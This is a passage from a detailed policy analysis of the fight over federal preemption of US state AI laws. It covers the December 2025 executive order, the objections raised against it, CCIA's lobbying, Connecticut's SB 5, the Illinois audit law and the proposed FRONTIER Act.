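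Butler also argued that the Justice Department has no standing to challenge state laws on its own, and predicted that it would join companies' lawsuits instead. The first point is open to dispute, because in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the federal government sued a state over its immigration law and won on most of the provisions at issue. In that case, however, the government could rely on federal immigration statutes, and there is no comparable statute for AI.

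His prediction was right about Colorado. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's AI Act, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). One of the department's arguments, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, was that Colorado's exemption for AI systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" allowed different treatment of protected groups without the justification that the Constitution requires. This equal-treatment argument can succeed even if the interstate commerce theory fails.

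No court ruled on the challenge to Colorado's AI act before the state replaced it. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement centered on notices to consumers, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado had amended the act before, so it is hard to know how much credit the administration deserves.

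Groups on both sides of the preemption debate object to using federal agencies to preempt state AI laws. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. TechFreedom (2025), which had argued that state laws could burden AI, told the White House that the FCC had no authority to preempt them. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor, a bipartisan group of 23 state attorneys general told the FCC the same thing in a separate inquiry the agency had opened before the order.

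The FTC's proposal on "truthful outputs" met similar resistance. EPIC (2026) said the agency had not shown how obeying a state law could deceive customers. The State Attorneys General (2026) who filed joint comments objected to what they saw as the proposal's premise, that AI outputs are "inherently neutral and reliable". Even the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, found that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. It suggested a narrower reading, that the FTC may only mean that complying with a state law is no defence against a federal deception charge. This would give companies useful guidance but leave the state law in force.

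### The policy objection

Consumer groups argued that Trump was attacking state protections before federal ones existed to replace them. Ben Winters called the order "a last-ditch effort to prop up Big Tech" in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025). Pat Garofalo, in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), accused the administration of trying to "intimidate and blackmail states".

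Garofalo also said that the order "can't wipe out enacted state laws". If so, it removes no protection directly, and the policy objection has to be that it will lead legislators to drop or weaken their bills. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made that argument when she called the order "designed to chill state-level action", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

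Six months later, there was little sign that the order had generally discouraged states from regulating AI. The Associated Press reported that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill requiring independent audits of large AI developers. States had moved away from broad laws on AI bias, but the Associated Press attributed that to governors who thought such laws were too hard on the industry.

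Aalok Mehta made a more detailed case in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy and security think tank. He called preemption "a worthwhile goal" and expected fragmentation to become a bigger problem. But he saw little evidence that state laws had slowed AI development so far, and said the order put "the cart before the horse". Congress had been working on a general privacy law for more than 20 years, so he thought states were right to doubt promises of a federal AI law.

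Mehta also argued, contrary to CCIA, that people will trust AI less and adopt it more slowly if the federal government attacks state rules before it has its own. He cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible. He could be right about adoption, but a survey of opinions is weak evidence for it, since many people who worry about AI use it anyway.

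Among supporters, Castro replied that Congress would keep stalling without pressure. The White House sent Congress a framework three months after the order, but Congress had still not passed a statute a year after the signing. R Street, also a supporter, replied that states could still enforce general laws on consumer protection and civil rights. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, rejected that kind of argument on the grounds that nearly 100 measures in 38 states reflected legislators' judgement that existing law was not enough.

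Congress has also preempted state laws without replacing them. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which preempted state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting federal regulation of them. Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better. The act is a counterexample to the claim that preemption always needs new federal rules, but it gives the order little support, because Congress made the decision and limited it to particular subjects. The institute considered the 2025 moratorium unprecedented in substance and scope.

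### The federalism objection

State officials objected to the order as an intrusion on their authority, regardless of their views on particular AI laws. Eight days after the signing, five national organisations representing legislatures, state governments, cities, mayors and state technology officials asked Trump to reconsider. In NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), they said the order created uncertainty about federal funding and could lead to costly litigation. They instead proposed a working group of federal, state and local officials so that state experience could inform a national policy.

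Opposition came from both parties. More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed an open letter in June 2026 against preemption in a House bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They complained that the bill would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. Butler noted that prominent Republican governors had opposed adding a moratorium to the defence bill in 2025.

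Some conservatives object to a moratorium but accept preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium from the 2025 budget bill. In March 2026 she released her own draft bill, which would preempt conflicting state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

The federalism objection also has a constitutional version. Hung (2026), in a Georgetown law journal, examined the 2025 moratorium under the Tenth Amendment and the anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from giving orders to state governments. In the leading recent case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. Congress can preempt state law by regulating private companies or giving them rights, but it can't tell legislatures what to enact. The Court treated the federal airline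 deregulation law as valid because it in effect gave airlines a right to set their own prices. Congress could probably draft an AI law the same way.

R Street replied that federalism also counts against state AI laws, because if companies adopt the strictest state's rules everywhere, California's legislators end up setting policy for people in Texas who cannot vote them out. The complaint is reasonable, as New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports shows, but after the pork case it is mostly one for Congress to address.

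### EPIC's alternative

Butler does not oppose a national AI law. At the December 2026 panel, he said Congress should identify the strongest protections states have adopted and match them in federal legislation, Keith reported. Where state and federal law directly conflict, he would have courts decide case by case under ordinary conflict preemption. Shortly before the order, the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, had similarly proposed a strong federal floor that includes bans on the most dangerous uses of AI.

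EPIC's approach would make New York's 72 hours the federal deadline for incident reports. A state could still choose 48 hours the following year, and a company able to meet that deadline could not argue in court that the two laws conflict. EPIC's approach would reduce the differences between state laws but still allow new ones, while Schruers wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states.

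That panel, which included both Butler and Schruers, was the closest these critics came to answering CCIA directly. In their statements on the order, Winters, Garofalo and Butler criticised "Big Tech" in general, while Mehta and the state organisations addressed the administration. None of them named CCIA or disputed its $600 billion estimate, although Butler challenged the assumption behind the estimate, writing that there was "no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws".

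## CCIA's lobbying for preemption before and after the order

CCIA began arguing for preemption at least six months before Trump signed the December 2025 order and kept asking Congress to pass it afterwards. It also opposed individual state AI bills. By December 2026, Congress had not passed preemption, and Connecticut and Illinois had enacted AI bills that CCIA had asked their governors to veto.

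### The 2025 moratorium

In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into that year's budget bill. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, but it allowed laws that "facilitate" AI and made a narrow exception for criminal laws. Senator Ted Cruz's version was nearly identical but dropped the exception. It could have blocked a Utah law against AI-made child sexual abuse material, according to the Center for American Progress. Both companies and the federal government could have sued states to enforce the moratorium.

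CCIA's best-documented contribution was its May 2025 estimate that preemption would be worth up to $269 billion to the federal government. A fiscal argument suited a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority only if each provision has a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Cruz tried to meet that requirement by tying the moratorium to broadband money, then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years. Blackburn turned against the compromise, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

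Preemption had more support than the vote suggests. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, thought it failed because of how Cruz had drafted it to fit the budget rules, not because almost every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws.

The Center also reported that large technology companies and their trade groups had lobbied for the moratorium. It is unconfirmed whether CCIA lobbied senators directly, or what its federal lobbying disclosures list on AI preemption. The disclosures would not show how much CCIA spent on the issue, because they give one quarterly total for all of an organisation's lobbying.

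### The 2025 defence bill

Supporters of preemption then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 17 November 2025, news came out that House Republican leaders were considering the idea, and Trump publicly backed it the next day. On 20 November, CCIA (2025) released a report on the year's state AI bills, saying the bills raised concerns about an "emerging patchwork" of rules. Wagener's $600 billion estimate followed soon afterwards, with an explicit request that Congress preempt state laws that single out AI.

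Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass preemption without Democrats. Congress left preemption out, and Trump signed the order on 11 December.

### Requests to Congress in early 2026

Seven weeks after Trump signed the order, CCIA joined other groups in asking Congress for something close to another moratorium. Brian McMillan, its vice president for federal affairs, signed Americans for Prosperity's joint letter of 28 January 2026, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*. More than 40 organisations signed the letter, most of them conservative or free-market groups. NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association also signed.

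The signers wanted Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a national framework. They argued that existing laws would still apply in the meantime and that a time limit would keep Congress from locking in a policy too early. They did not say which state laws they meant or how long preemption should last. Their request was narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which covered nearly all state AI laws, but it too would have preempted state laws before federal rules existed to replace them.

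The letter also contains the closest thing to confirmed praise from CCIA for Trump's AI policy in the weeks after the order. The signers credited Trump and his administration with "foresight in recognizing the critical importance of AI" and said Trump had helped shape the national debate on regulation. They did not mention the order, the AI Litigation Task Force or the broadband condition.

On 20 March the White House released its legislative framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In CCIA's response, Schruers said the framework "underscores the urgency" of American leadership in AI. He urged Congress to work closely with industry experts and warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

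CCIA's response did not mention preemption or state laws. Since Schruers was addressing Congress, his warning must apply at least partly to federal rules. CCIA therefore wants more than uniformity, because a federal law could be uniform but so strict that its members would fight it in court. Calibrating rules to risk usually means putting heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI. Schruers did not say which uses are dangerous enough to justify a duty.

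### Connecticut's SB 5

While CCIA waited for Congress, it tried to stop a broad bill in Connecticut. According to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, SB 5 as enacted sets these main requirements:

- Developers of frontier models must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, investigate reports of catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers.
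- Operators of AI companions, chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, must look for signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and respond to them. They may not offer minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage harmful behaviour or engage in romantic or sexual interactions.
- Employers must tell applicants and workers when an automated system is a substantial factor in a decision about them, and explain the main reasons for an adverse decision.
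- Developers must make AI-generated images, audio and video detectable as such, with some exceptions.
- Companies that sell AI subscriptions must disclose the key terms first.

Most of the law took effect on 1 October 2026. The companion rules follow on 1 January 2027, and the employment rules apply to systems that employers deploy from October 2027. Users can sue over violations of the companion rules, while only the state's attorney general can enforce the employment rules.

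Supporters said they were responding to harm that had already happened. In the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), which summarises testimony on the bill, Senate Democrats cited minors whose AI companions had encouraged them to attempt suicide and a murder-suicide in Greenwich linked to chatbot use.

CCIA opposed the bill at a committee hearing on 4 March. Kyle Sepe, its state policy manager for the Northeast, set out the objections in CCIA's *SB 5* (2026). He argued that the definitions were so broad they could cover customer-service chats and office software. The bill required developers to make synthetic content "marked and detectable" but did not specify whether that meant a visible label, hidden metadata or both. Companion operators had to determine "reasonably" whether a user was an adult, which Sepe thought would push them to collect sensitive data to verify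 ages. He also predicted that users would ignore hourly reminders that they were talking to a machine, as many ignore cookie notices.

His best general argument was against rules that specify a technology. He wrote that if legislators had set detailed rules for two-factor authentication a few years ago, those rules might now hinder passkeys, a newer and secure way to log in. This is a good reason to regulate outcomes instead of methods, but it applies equally to Congress. A detailed federal AI law could go out of date just as quickly, and in all 50 states at once.

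Some of CCIA's complaints about definitions also came from supporters of the bill. The Connecticut AI Alliance, a group of colleges and other organisations, broadly supported SB 5 but asked the committee to narrow the term "frontier developer" so that it would not cover university researchers and small start-ups.

Legislators rewrote the bill in committee and amended it again in the Senate. The enacted law exempts customer-service chatbots, which addresses one of Sepe's objections, though it is unclear whether his testimony led to the exemption. The law still requires synthetic content to be "marked and detectable".

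The House gave the bill final approval on 1 May. On 6 May NetChoice asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, and CCIA did the same the next day. According to Broadband Breakfast, Sepe warned in CCIA's letter that "SB 5 risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", a sentence he had used as a heading in March. Lamont signed the bill on 27 May, according to the bill history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

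The employment rules are a good test of that warning, because California and Colorado also regulate AI in employment decisions. Marmor and colleagues compared the three states:

| | California | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out or appeal | Employer must offer one of them | Appeal only | Neither |
| Right to see and correct personal data | Yes | After an adverse decision | After an adverse decision |
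| Risk assessment | Yes | No | No |

These rules differ, but the comparison shows no reason an employer couldn't obey all three. An employer that gives notice, offers an appeal, lets people correct their data and assesses risks would probably meet most of the requirements in every state, though it would need to do some extra legal work.

One Connecticut requirement does look like the pointless paperwork CCIA complains about. Employers must tell people about their right to opt out of profiling under the state's privacy law, even though that right does not apply to employment.

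### The Illinois audit bill

CCIA's next veto request gives a better idea of which duties it might accept. On 5 June 2026 it asked Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois to veto SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year from 2028. In the request, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, argued that the audits were premature because there were no recognised standards for them, no licences for auditors and no body to oversee the work.

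She did not reject audits in principle, but she wanted Illinois to find out first whether qualified auditors existed, what standards they would use, how to keep their judgements consistent and whether the state should license them. She pointed to laws "recently adopted in Virginia and Connecticut" as a model and described Virginia's, which orders a study of independent verification before the state requires any. The Connecticut law was SB 5, which CCIA had asked Lamont to veto four weeks earlier. Citing SB 5 as a "far more responsible path" makes it harder to believe that the law was unworkable, although an association can approve of one part of a law it dislikes as a whole.

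The worry about standards was reasonable, since an audit against vague criteria can cost a lot and reveal little. But the requirement would not start until about 19 months after the letter. A legal deadline can also encourage firms to develop auditing expertise, because it guarantees them customers. SB 315 became law in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

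### The 2026 AI Landscape Report

CCIA announced its annual review of state AI bills on 1 December 2026 in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). According to the announcement, nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced bills to regulate AI, though it gives no totals for bills or laws. It lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the states most active on AI safety rules, and highlights the Illinois audits and new California laws on chatbots and digital replicas.

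Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Wagener had counted 1,134 for 2025, but may have defined an AI bill differently. Engine also found that states had shifted from broad laws toward narrower ones on particular products and uses. Interest was bipartisan. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

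CCIA called the patchwork "emerging" in November 2025 and described requirements as "increasingly fragmented" a year later. By CCIA's own account, the problem the December 2025 order was supposed to address got worse after Trump signed it.

CCIA responded by again asking for "a consistent national approach", in Stokes's words. She also called for "targeted, practical safeguards" that hold the right people responsible for harmful conduct. In the announcement, CCIA objects to bills that would make developers liable for what users do with their systems, so it presumably wants users to bear more of that responsibility.

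### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill closest to a national standard covers much less than CCIA complains about. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a separate bill based on part of the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

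The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Few companies work at that scale. The covered developers' duties would vary with their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

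In return, section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, would have survived. The clause also seems to have protected AI developers in general, so smaller developers might have escaped new state duties without taking on any federal ones, depending on how the bill defines "AI developers."

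Even in that form, section 9(b) would have left most state AI laws untouched. It did not cover chatbots, hiring or the labelling of synthetic images, which are the subjects of most of SB 5's rules for business and many of the state laws that CCIA tracks.

Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that turns section 9(b) into floor preemption. Illinois could presumably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports if Congress chose a longer one. Developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

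CCIA's position on the bill is unconfirmed. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, when it still had the preemption clause that industry would prefer.

The bill will expire in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. Democrats will hold the House majority in the next Congress, so Trahan's floor is a more likely starting point than the original clause. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has tried to add preemption to the defence bill pending in December 2026.

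The National Governors Association wants federal rules for national risks and state rules to protect consumers, workers and children, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act roughly fits that division, but CCIA's request for one standard does not, because many of the laws it objects to protect consumers and children.

### The December 2026 panel

CCIA announced its landscape report on the same day that Schruers said, as Keith reported, that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective".

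Schruers described preemption as a means to a harmonised national approach. This sounds like a concession, and it differs in emphasis from CCIA's earlier arguments. Wagener estimated that preemption would produce savings even without a federal standard, and the January letter asked Congress to preempt state laws before writing one.

But that approach still requires ceiling preemption, at least for the subjects that the federal law covers, because any state can break the uniformity by passing a stricter law unless Congress forbids it. He mostly restated CCIA's position in terms that might appeal to a Democratic House. Accepting Trahan's floor would be a real change, but Keith does not report that he did.

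Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, disagreed with him on the panel. Earlier in 2026, Fiefia withdrew his own bill, which would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but he plans to bring it back. He would let Congress handle catastrophic risks but leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He also criticised three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

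Schruers repeated the argument about audits that Stokes had made in Illinois, saying that legislators should first decide what an audit measures and which standards apply. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. CCIA might therefore accept an audit requirement built on such standards, but Schruers did not commit to one.

As far as its confirmed statements show, CCIA has not publicly offered a specific set of binding federal duties in exchange for preemption. The closest it came was in March, when Sepe testified to a state committee that CCIA supports "appropriate transparency disclosures and robust data protections for minors", but he was describing good policy in general, not proposing a trade to Congress. Disclosure is probably the easiest duty for CCIA's largest members to accept, because those that build frontier models already have to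 publish safety frameworks in California.
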